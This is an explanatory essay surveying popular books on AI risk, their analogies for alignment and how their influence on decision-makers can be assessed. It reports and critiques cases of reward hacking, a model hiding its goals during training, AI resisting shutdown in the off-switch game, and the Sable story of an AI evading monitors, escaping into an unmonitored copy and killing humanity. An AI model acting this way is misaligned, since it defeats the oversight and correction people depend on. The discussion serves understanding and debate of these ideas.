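# Popular books on AI risk: how they explain alignment and how they reach influential readers

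## The books, their readers and what counts as influence

Popular books on AI risk argue to general readers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The genre became widely known in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the worry is much older. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920 to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the mid-twentieth century. Miles Brundage noted in a review of *Superintelligence* that people had previously discussed the worry mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalism.

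Most of the titles that followed are trade books, which ordinary bookshops sell to general readers. Whether their authors are right is a separate question from whether the books changed what powerful people did. Both questions depend on a few terms that the authors share.

### Four ideas in plain words

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Having a goal here doesn't require feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it defends its pieces, sets traps and usually wins. A gardener might reward a machine for leaving as few dry tomato plants in view as possible. The gardener wants watered plants, but the machine can earn the same reward by covering its camera. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a similar case from a 2017 experiment, in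 which a simulated agent with this kind of reward put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

The reward was wrong in that example, but training can also fail when the reward is right. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to collect keys for their own sake. When there were plenty of keys, it ignored the chests. He adds that misalignment comes in degrees. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

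An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, along with an advanced civilisation whose flaws can never be repaired. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential risks*, compares humanity's future to that of a single person, which can end through death but also through severe brain damage or a life sentence in prison.

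The concept matters to donors because of a calculation Bostrom bases on it. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it makes no difference when someone lives. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think creating extra happy people does not make the world better.

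The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In an interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom illustrated the underlying idea with psychopaths, who are often good at working out what other people feel but don't care about the pain they detect. Since humans can understand feelings without caring about them, a machine could too. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the much more extreme example of a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on a beach.

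*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios of this kind highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute split between intelligence and values. This objection is strongest as a claim that such a machine is unlikely, since Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible. He states that it does not tell us how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. Thorstad offers some evidence from current systems. He told a language model that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This reassuringly suggests that the model understands moral reasons, but it does not show that the model is moved by them, since a psychopath could give the same answer.

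Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. In Bostrom's example, people with all sorts of ambitions file tax returns, though hardly any of them have an urge to, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all those ambitions. A machine might likewise resist being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

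Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many agents would therefore pursue it and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and he argues that the leading arguments fail to establish it. He writes that money is useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

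Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He models an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own standards, and supposes that its ranking of outcomes is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An aim is convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power qualifies, in several versions. But in many situations nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals, which limits the result's predictive use. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case the popular books warn about.

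Neither thesis settles how hard alignment is. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), the most recent of the major books leaves that question open, along with whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity and what would happen in the years before anyone built one.

### The main books

All seven books below discuss AI that could exceed human abilities, though some devote only part of their length to it. The authors use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Each book's intended readers are partly inferred from its subject, its publisher and the author's remarks.

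| Book | Author | Year | Type of publisher | Intended reader | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | University press (Oxford) | Educated readers willing to follow a long argument | A superintelligence would be hard to control and could decide humanity's fate |
| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark, physicist | 2017 | Trade (Knopf) | General readers | Advanced AI could lead anywhere from utopia to extinction, so people should discuss now which future they want |
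| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 2019 | Trade (Viking) | General readers and AI researchers | Machines with fixed objectives are dangerous; safer ones would remain unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour |
| *The Precipice* | Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | Trade (Hachette) | General readers, including potential donors | Humanity runs a serious risk of existential catastrophe this century, with AI as the largest single source |
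| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian, writer | 2020 | Trade (W. W. Norton) | General readers curious about machine learning | AI systems already depart from what their makers intend, and researchers are trying to close the gap |
| *The Coming Wave* | Mustafa Suleyman, AI entrepreneur, with Michael Bhaskar | 2023 | Trade (Crown) | General, business and policy readers | AI and synthetic biology will spread quickly, and societies must find a way to contain them |
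| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers | 2025 | Trade (Little, Brown) | The general public | A superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so the world must stop the work |

*Superintelligence* is unlike the other books. A university press published it, and Bostrom had published its two theses in a philosophy journal two years earlier. The 2016 edition has a chapter with the same title as that article. Yet the sales copy for Bostrom (2014) promised to explain new terms to the general reader. Bostrom told Fitch that he had no target audience in mind, and that he wrote for an earlier version of himself, hoping that what he would have found useful might help others.

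An earlier popular book, *Our Final Invention* (2013) by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, warned of the same danger. Some popular authors on AI don't agree that the danger is real. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry more about what humans do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025) and treat predictions of doom as another form of industry hype.

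### Five steps from page to action

Elite attention is the time and priority that people with power over money, research or law give to an issue. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of how accounts of AI risk affect government, offers one reason to study it. The paper uses the idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of a technological future that shape what institutions fund and regulate, and includes warnings of extinction from AI among its examples. Many people and works spread such a picture, so its success does not show what any one book contributed.

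Claims about a book's influence often run together five different things:

1. Hearing of the book, for instance through a headline or a friend.
2. Reading it.
3. Giving the issue priority, by spending time on it or putting it on an agenda.
4. Changing one's belief about how likely or how serious the danger is.
5. Acting, for example by funding research, changing jobs or drafting a law.

The order can vary. A legislator may hold a hearing on AI risk because voters ask for one, without having a view of their own. A donor may set aside a month to look into the issue and end up less worried. Some people act on a book they know only from a colleague's summary.

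In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth describes finishing the book and recommending it to friends. He found Bostrom convincing on how quickly a human-level machine might improve itself, and was alarmed that developers in a race would skip precautions. The notes show that he read the book and took it seriously, but they can't show that it changed his mind, because he did not record what he had believed before. They also describe no decision that he took as a result.

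### Attribution and the ranking of evidence

Attribution means working out how much of a change the book caused, as opposed to its author's other work, events or other people. The ideal comparison is with a world in which the book never appeared and everything else stayed the same, but nobody can observe that world.

A book's influence is especially hard to separate from that of its author's other work. Someone who met the orthogonality thesis in 2014 may have found it in Bostrom's book, in his article or in a conversation with someone who had read either. Yudkowsky had been writing about dangerous AI for well over a decade before his 2025 book. For the later titles, events may also explain a reader's concern. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a minister could easily have started thinking about AI without reading a book, and in 2023 the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton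 and Yoshua Bengio gave public warnings of their own. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to pick up a book about it, so the fact that a book's readers are worried is weak evidence that the book influenced them.

A reading list in the Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* presents *Superintelligence* as the book that launched modern AI safety concerns. The history in *TASRA* includes earlier academic work on the subject, from 2001 and 2008, which makes it hard to argue that the ideas began with the book. It is more plausible that the book drew attention to these concerns, but showing this would require evidence about particular people.

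The best evidence is a dated account by the decision-maker, such as a founder or official, ideally written close to the time. It should say which book they read, what they thought beforehand and what they did next. Such an account can cover all five steps. It is still testimony, and people tidy up their motives in retrospect, so a note from the same month deserves more trust than a recollection ten years later.

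A citation in an official document ranks second. It has a date, anyone can check it, and it shows that the book reached at least one person involved in the drafting. It is much weaker evidence that the book shaped the document's conclusions, because a staff member may have added the reference to support a conclusion the committee had already reached.

Public endorsements come third, and they vary in strength. The weakest is the blurb, a short endorsement by a known person, printed on or in the book to help sell it. Publishers and authors usually ask for blurbs, often from people who already agreed with the author. An unsolicited endorsement is stronger, though even an enthusiastic online post may come from someone who has read only a chapter.

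Authors' reports rank fourth. Bostrom told Fitch that one of his aims had been to draw attention to the problem, and that he considered this achieved because many people now took it seriously, including some funders and technical researchers. He was well placed to notice the change, but he had a stake in the answer, and authors hear more from readers whom a book has moved than from those who gave up on it. His statement is evidence of priority, the third step, but does not show how much of the new attention came from the book.

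Sales rank last as evidence of influence because they don't show who read the book or whether any buyer had power over funding, research or law. A book with modest sales could still matter a great deal if fifty people with that power read it.

The dates are worth checking at every rank. A donor who funded AI safety research before a book came out did not do so because of the book, unless they had seen a draft.

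## Analogies and stories used to explain alignment

The stories in these books probably reach more people than the arguments do. Someone who knows *Superintelligence* only from a colleague's summary is likely to have heard about the paperclips, and may never have heard of the orthogonality thesis. To accept the case for AI risk, a reader has to believe that machines could become more capable than people, that such machines could end up with goals nobody wanted, that they would resist correction, and that they could then take control. No single story supports all four claims, and a story that makes one of them vivid can leave the others without any support.

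### Gorillas, gods and an owl

The simplest comparison is the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) points out that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans choose to allow them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

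Russell's gorilla comparison correctly teaches readers that one species can lose control of its future to another that bears it no ill will. It is weaker as a prediction, because gorillas did not design humans, decide what humans would want or test early versions of them. Natural selection also gave humans appetites that put them in competition with other apes, and a machine need not have such appetites. Russell doesn't rest his case on the comparison. He writes that if unease about smarter machines were all anyone had to go on, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of human-level AI, a ban he dislikes and thinks would be hard to enforce. He therefore goes on to ask why better AI might turn out badly.

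Yudkowsky and Soares use a parable about a game between gods, which Scott Alexander quotes in his Astral Codex Ten review of their book. Each god sponsors a family of species. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The others are baffled, because his apes have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see which part of the animal will produce the rocket fuel.

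The parable is good at showing why a list of things a computer can't physically do is poor reassurance, since early humans had no rockets either. But it relies on hindsight. It uses the one contest that brains won by a huge margin, and a reader still needs a separate reason to think that the next jump in intelligence would matter as much.

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about a flock of sparrows who are tired of building nests. They decide that an owl could help with the work, look after their old and young, and watch out for the cat, so they set off to find an owl egg. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder of the flock answers that taming sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, and soon discover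 how hard it is without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the ending open and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl egg illustrates that people who build a powerful thing first may not get a chance to make it safe afterwards. Everybody knows that owls eat sparrows, so the fable can't help anyone decide whether an advanced AI would be dangerous. The egg is also misleading, because developers have released AI systems in a long series of versions, and safety researchers can practise on each of them. Bostrom responds to this objection later in the book by warning of a "treacherous turn". A machine that is still weak has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how it will act once it is powerful.

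### Instructions that leave something out

Russell begins with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, even when he touched his food, drink and family. Russell credits the underlying point, that people can't define their purposes completely and correctly, to Norbert Wiener, who had reached it by 1960. In one of Russell's modern versions, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person so that it can test millions of compounds. In another, a machine uses a chemical reaction to stop the oceans turning acidic, and the reaction consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

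In a more ordinary example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. The instruction mentions only time, so a car that took it literally would drive at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. Russell's general point is that a system often pushes whatever the instruction omits to an extreme value, because it will give up any amount of it for a small gain in what the instruction mentions. A passenger who keeps adding conditions will eventually get something close to a skilled driver, but nobody could be so confident of listing every condition for a machine that runs medical research.

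The Midas story is a less helpful guide to what a machine would understand. His wish was granted literally, while today's language models are fairly good at working out what people mean. When Thorstad asked a model about curing cancer, in a case almost identical to Russell's example, it refused to give people tumours. Russell doesn't think machines have to be literal either. He imagines a woman at a petrol station in the desert who sends her robot for coffee. The station has none, so the robot travels two hundred miles to the nearest town and comes back ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup. Russell argues that a well-designed robot would treat her order as a clue to what she wanted.

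Bostrom considers the same objection in *Superintelligence*. He replies that a machine might know what its programmers meant and not care, which is essentially his point about psychopaths.

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme example, which Bostrom described in a 2003 paper and again in his book. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe to paperclip production. Steven Poole retells the story in his *Spectator* review of *Human Compatible*, adding that the machine would disable its own off switch. In a few lines, the story introduces readers to both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and shows that neither depends on the machine being malicious.

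In Poole's telling, the trouble starts because nobody told the machine when to stop. Bostrom had already argued that asking for exactly a million paperclips would not solve this. A machine that cares only about having made a million can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep acquiring resources and checking. This argument holds only if the machine values nothing besides its target and will go to any length for a slightly better chance of reaching it. Thorstad's point about robbing banks applies here, since an agent with several other values would stop much sooner.

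The early users of the paperclip example disagree about its lesson. Most readers take it as a warning about careless instructions. Yudkowsky, one of those early users, has since said he meant a different failure, in which the makers ask for something sensible but training produces a machine with an arbitrary goal.

Brian Christian relies on true cases in *The Alignment Problem*. The best known dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game called *CoastRunners*. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to keep hitting them. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

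Christian also describes a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away, so it went round in circles. The remedy for this kind of mistake is to subtract as much for moving away as the program earns for moving closer, so that a complete circle earns no net reward.

These cases are the books' best evidence that a system can meet its stated objective without doing what its designers intended, because sceptics cannot dismiss them as science fiction. But they support only a modest conclusion. The boat program had no concept of a race, and its makers noticed the problem by watching the screen. It did nothing to stop them from fixing it. The example leaves out most of the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

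Russell's own present-day example is more contentious. He writes that social media algorithms, which are designed to maximise clicks, learned to change people's preferences so that their clicks became easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The mechanism is plausible, but he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, which is a very large historical change to attribute to a recommendation algorithm. According to Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Russell traces such examples to systems that do what people tell them instead of what people really want, then argues that a superintelligent system would have the same problem.

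### Goals that nobody wrote down

Midas and the boat program both had a badly chosen target. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about a machine that is trained on a good target but ends up with different goals. Their central comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it produced creatures who want sex, food, status and many other things. Very few people try to have as many children as they can, and Alexander's summary mentions some who join celibate religious orders, use contraception or devote their lives to quantum gravity. In the same way, training an AI to follow commands might produce a system whose goals are only loosely connected to obedience.

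*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* then applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with constant delight. If one small complication is added, Mink prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those instead. In a third version, strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids do for human pleasure. In the last version, it prefers angry partners, for no reason that anyone could have guessed. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares call even the first version a toy example and think reality would be messier. They also expect Mink to hide its preferences during training, because its makers are happy when it says it enjoys good conversations.

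The phrase "grown, not crafted" explains why the makers couldn't simply look inside and check. Engineers write the procedure that trains a modern AI system, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody writes the behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet work out most of it from the numbers. This explanation corrects an important misconception for readers who had pictured programmers typing in rules.

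*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of the book, objects to treating the fact that AI is grown as a reason to expect it to have strange, alien values. Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI by hand. Collier thinks the authors would answer that the dangers of superintelligence don't depend on how anyone builds it, but she wonders why, in that case, they spend so long on how current systems work. Two independent arguments can support the same conclusion, but readers should know that the authors held this view before the evidence they now cite for it existed.

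Collier adds that growing AI systems might even help. Today's most capable systems learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and their misbehaviour so far has had familiar motives. The book's example of an alien result is "Sydney", the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier finds it closer to a jealous ex-girlfriend, and notes that developers have since made such hostility very rare. She grants that the same remedies may fail on far more capable systems, but objects that the book uses the problem as evidence without mentioning them.

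Some people who work on AI have criticized the comparison with evolution. One of them, the researcher Quintin Pope, argued in 2023, before the book came out, that Yudkowsky was comparing the wrong things. Natural selection acted on genes, which only build a brain and its capacity to learn. The brain then picked up most of its particular wants from experience. Training acts directly on the AI's network, so on this view it is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution, and people do tend to want things like those that rewarded them.

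Evolution also differs from AI training in other ways. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have cared about it, whereas a language model has read a great deal about what people want. Nobody was overseeing evolution who could step in when people began using contraception, but a developer who sees a system drifting can retrain it. The weakest objection seems to be some critics' claim that evolution didn't fail, since there are now about eight billion people. In countries where people can easily choose how many children to have, birth rates have fallen far below what is biologically possible, as one would expect if people never had reproduction itself as their goal.

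Yudkowsky had answered the main objection, that training doesn't work like evolution, in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. His argument doesn't depend on the two being alike. He claims that optimising very hard for a target, even a simple and exact one, doesn't by itself give the resulting mind that target as its goal, and that humans are the only known example of such optimisation producing general intelligence. He would add that developers can correct a system by retraining it only if they can see its faults and it doesn't stop them from acting.

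The comparison with human evolution shows that an AI's goals can differ from its makers' wishes, and the laboratory agent that went on collecting keys gives this some independent support. But a single example is little evidence of how often this happens. The comparison is also much less informative about the size of the gap, since nothing in human evolution indicates whether an AI's goals would end up as far from its makers' wishes as Mink's, or about as far as an excessive fondness for people drinking green tea.

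### A robot that lets people switch it off

Russell's most precise device is a small calculation about whether a machine with the wrong goal would let anyone stop it. Instrumental convergence suggests that a machine with a fixed goal would not. Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences and are unsure what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives a fuller version of the mathematics.

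In his example, a robot called Robbie is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. It doesn't know whether she will like the hotel and its price. As far as it can tell, the value of the booking to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. It has three options:

- It can book at once. The average of −40 and +60 is +10.
- It can drop the plan, which is worth 0.
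- It can explain the plan and let Harriet switch it off. There is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, in which case its value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. There is a 40% chance that she vetoes it, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18.

Waiting beats acting by 8 points because Harriet can veto the bookings she would dislike. Those bookings make up 40% of the possibilities and have an average value of −20, so her veto avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. If asking her caused more than 8 points' worth of annoyance, Robbie would do better to go ahead without asking.

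Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the result for any set of beliefs that includes some chance of benefit and some chance of harm, as long as the human approves good plans and vetoes bad ones. They also show what happens without the uncertainty. If Robbie is certain that the booking is worth +10, it can learn nothing from Harriet's answer, so acting and waiting are worth the same. If there is also a 1% chance that Harriet vetoes the booking by mistake, the value of waiting falls to 9.9, which gives Robbie a reason to disable the switch.

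Human error weakens the result even when the robot is unsure. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*, or 18 − 26*e*, which stays above 10 until she is wrong about 31% of the time. But *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a more confident robot, which puts the plan's value between −10 and +90, and this leaves almost no room for error.

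| What the robot believes | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Value of waiting, if the human errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which it acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and +60 | +10 | +18 | +15.4 | About 31% |
| Between −10 and +90 | +40 | +40.5 | +36.4 | About 1.2% |
| Certainly +10 | +10 | +10 | +9 | 0% |

A robot should sometimes ignore its human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also warn designers against simply making a robot more uncertain about what people want, because a robot with very little idea of this is not much use. Some human errors do more damage than others. In their model of a fallible human, mistakes are more common when little is at stake, while Neth's Harriet is equally likely to err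 whether the stakes are high or low.

The most serious objection is what Yudkowsky called the problem of fully updated deference. Robbie waits because it can learn from Harriet's answer. A robot that has observed people for long enough may have nothing useful left to learn from her answer. Its beliefs are then fully updated, and it has no further reason to defer. This is harmless if those beliefs are true, but if they are false, the robot will resist being switched off just when people most need to do it.

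Russell asks in the book whether a robot that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring, and answers "yes and yes". In the benign case, the robot started out giving some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences. It will end up certain and right, and she will never want to switch it off. In the other case, the robot excluded the truth from the start. If Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and the robot has assumed a figure between 25 and 75 cents, it will become certain that the answer is 25. With higher stakes, a robot that never considered that people might care about the colour of the sky could turn it orange to improve the climate.

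Russell's remedy is to never rule out any possible preference in advance. He admits that this is difficult in practice and that he knows of no working robots of this kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already constructed scenarios in which a programmer's errors remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would rather safety depend on something smaller, such as one carefully checked component, than on all of the robot's initial beliefs being right. *Human Control* (2023), a paper on definitions and algorithms for controlling AI, also lists this vulnerability to programmer error and adds that these robots may ignore a human who is not rational enough.

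Neth's version of the point is the most damaging to Russell's proposal as a solution. The proposal was attractive because nobody would have to specify human preferences correctly. But if the robot's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, somebody has to specify the beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Even an unsure robot might avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. They find that a robot may then sometimes avoid shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human.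 Russell co-authored that paper too, so he has helped to show the limits of his own example.

The hotel example is still a useful teaching device, because a reader who follows the sums learns that obedience can come from uncertainty and doesn't have to be a separate rule. Its drawback is the homely setting. Alexander compares Robbie to a butler from *The Jetsons*, and a mistaken hotel booking gives little sense of a machine that could overpower its owner.

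### Two stories of takeover

*Life 3.0* opens with a short story by Tegmark about the Omega Team, a secret group within a company. The team builds an AI called Prometheus, which is especially good at designing AI and improves itself within a day. The team first earns money by having Prometheus do online piecework, then moves into films, technology companies and news channels. The public comes to trust the channels, which gradually change people's politics. By the end, one power runs the whole planet for the first time.

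Tegmark's Prometheus story makes it easier to imagine how a machine without a body could acquire power, since each stage uses money, technology or persuasion in ways that people already do. But the Omegas use Prometheus to take over the world themselves, and keep it confined because they fear it might escape, so the story isn't about misalignment. Tegmark leaves the ways it might break out to a later chapter. Even Russell blurs this distinction when he describes the story as one in which the machine gradually assumes control. Readers who remember it his way will miss its warning that a small group of people could seize power with an obedient superintelligence, which solving alignment would not prevent.

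The extinction scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* involves a misaligned AI called Sable. A company called DeepAI runs the new system on all its chips at once to attack some hard mathematical problems. Sable gets much cleverer with more chips, and during the run it develops a way of thinking that its monitors can't follow. It arranges for its new aims to pass into the weaker version that DeepAI releases to the public. Some copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and set up a larger, unmonitored Sable.

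Sable doesn't kill everyone at that point, because it still needs people to keep the power on. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes, on average, twelve kinds of cancer a month later. People hand over huge amounts of computing power to search for cures and let AI run much of the economy. Once Sable has enough machines of its own, people die, either because Sable kills them deliberately or because waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

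The story explains well why a hostile machine might help people for years. Alexander recommends the book but thinks the story is its weak point. He objects most to the sudden gain from extra chips, which he calls an unjustified assumption that turns a gradual process with many competing AIs into one where a single system abruptly becomes dangerous. Every further twist gives readers another chance to stop believing the story. Alexander has a stake here because he worked on *AI 2027*, a rival scenario in which misalignment develops slowly during ordinary testing and companies hand over control because doing so is profitable.

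Collier makes a similar criticism of the argument behind the story. The authors say humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. She thinks this makes sense only if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, an idea the authors give two sentences in the introduction. She reports Yudkowsky's reply that his arguments don't depend on such a leap, but she disagrees. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from each generation of systems, and the authors would need to explain why that learning won't carry over.

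Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's story as only one example of how things might go. The standard defence of such stories is that a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. This comparison is reasonable, but it also means that the story's details are not evidence for its ending, because the confidence comes entirely from the assumption that Sable is by far the better player.

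### Which device suits which step

The devices differ in how a doubtful reader could test them, as well as in what they explain.

| Type | Examples | Step it explains best | What a doubter can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | The sparrows, the game between gods | Why safety work should come first, and why intelligence brings power | Very little, since the author chooses the characters and the ending |
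| Thought experiment | King Midas, the paperclip maximiser, Mink | How a harmless-looking goal could lead to disaster | Whether the machine has to be so single-minded |
| Comparison with nature | Gorillas, human evolution | Why the makers of a mind may not control it or get the goals they selected for | Whether AI differs from the natural case in a way that matters |
| Real case | The boat race, the bicycle | How a system can satisfy its reward and defeat the purpose | The original experiment, and whether a repair works elsewhere |
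| Scenario | The Omega Team, Sable | How software could gain power in the physical world | Each link in the chain, although the author can replace a broken one |
| Small model | The off-switch game | Why a machine might accept correction | The assumptions, by changing them and redoing the sums |

"The Off-Switch Game" has attracted the most exact criticism because it states its assumptions, so Neth could alter one of them and report the error rate at which the result fails. Nobody can test the Scronkfinkle fable this way. A fable can still be the better choice for a reader with only five minutes, as long as nobody later cites it as evidence.

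Most of the analogies and stories concern goals, and a reader of several of these books will see half a dozen ways a machine could end up with the wrong ones. Alexander wonders whether that is the step most people doubt. To support the claim that such a machine would defeat humanity, the books offer a comparison with apes, a parable and some invented histories, but no real case or worked model.

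## How authors choose what to simplify, leave out and answer

Some of the gaps in these books are deliberate. Space in a trade book is limited, so a chapter on one objection leaves less room for others, and readers can stop at any page. Authors have to decide which terms to drop, where to put technical detail, which objections to answer and what to move online. Their decisions depend heavily on the readers they have in mind.

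### The reader each author had in mind

Bostrom made the fewest concessions. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he writes that he tried to make the book easy to read but doubts that he quite succeeded. He tells non-technical readers that they can get the point of a mathematical passage from the surrounding text. He also says that he placed his many uses of "possibly" and "might" carefully. As Brundage notes, he still expects to have made many mistakes. These qualifications make his argument more accurate but harder to retell.

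Christian worked more like a journalist. He writes in *The Alignment Problem* that he drew on nearly a hundred formal interviews over about four years, and he explains much of the technical material through the people who discovered it. Readers learn what a researcher was trying to do before they learn why it went wrong. This method also limited him to what researchers had already found, which is probably one reason he says little about superintelligence.

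Darren McKee (2023), in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, said he wrote *Uncontrollable* because he knew of no up-to-date book devoted to AI safety for newcomers. In later comments, he described his reader as someone who would pick up a non-fiction book about AI but has no background in science, a group he said includes many influential people. He reasoned that an engaging general book was unlikely to lose scientific readers, whereas a book written for them might lose everyone else.

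Writing for a general audience was a bigger change for Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares calls the two of them "nerds to our bones" and says that writing a popular book at all took them well outside their comfort zones. One reader's post, *IABIED and memetic engineering*, describes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), as simpler and less abrasive than Yudkowsky's usual writing, and aimed at decision-makers among the general public.

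Simplifying the argument lost them the approval of some readers who already knew it. Collier found the book more accessible than their earlier work but much less coherent, and she advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. McKee may be right that specialists will keep reading a simpler book, but they will also notice the missing steps.

### Which terms to drop

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to yomoyomo (2026), a Japanese columnist and translator who reviewed the book, they do so because people disagree so much about what it means. Some of the disagreements listed by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, are whether AGI has to match human performance or exceed it, whether all tasks count or only mental ones, and whether what matters is economically valuable work or learning new things as efficiently as people do.

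The ambiguity would have damaged this book in particular, because a reader who takes AGI to mean software that can do most office jobs will find it absurd that AGI would kill everyone. With "superintelligence", that reader at least understands that the book is about something far more capable than a good employee.

AI companies and newspapers use the term constantly, so when a book avoids it, readers have to work out for themselves how the machine in the book relates to the one in the news. The science writer Adam Becker complains that the replacement, "superintelligence", is itself vague, according to yomoyomo's summary of his review in *The Atlantic*.

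Bostrom took the opposite approach and gave his readers a large new vocabulary. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* includes many of his expressions, such as "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough superiority to control most of the universe's resources single-handedly. Such terms let researchers refer to an exact idea in a few words, but they burden casual readers, who have to remember what each one means many pages later.

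### Where to put technical detail

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed at which a machine's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

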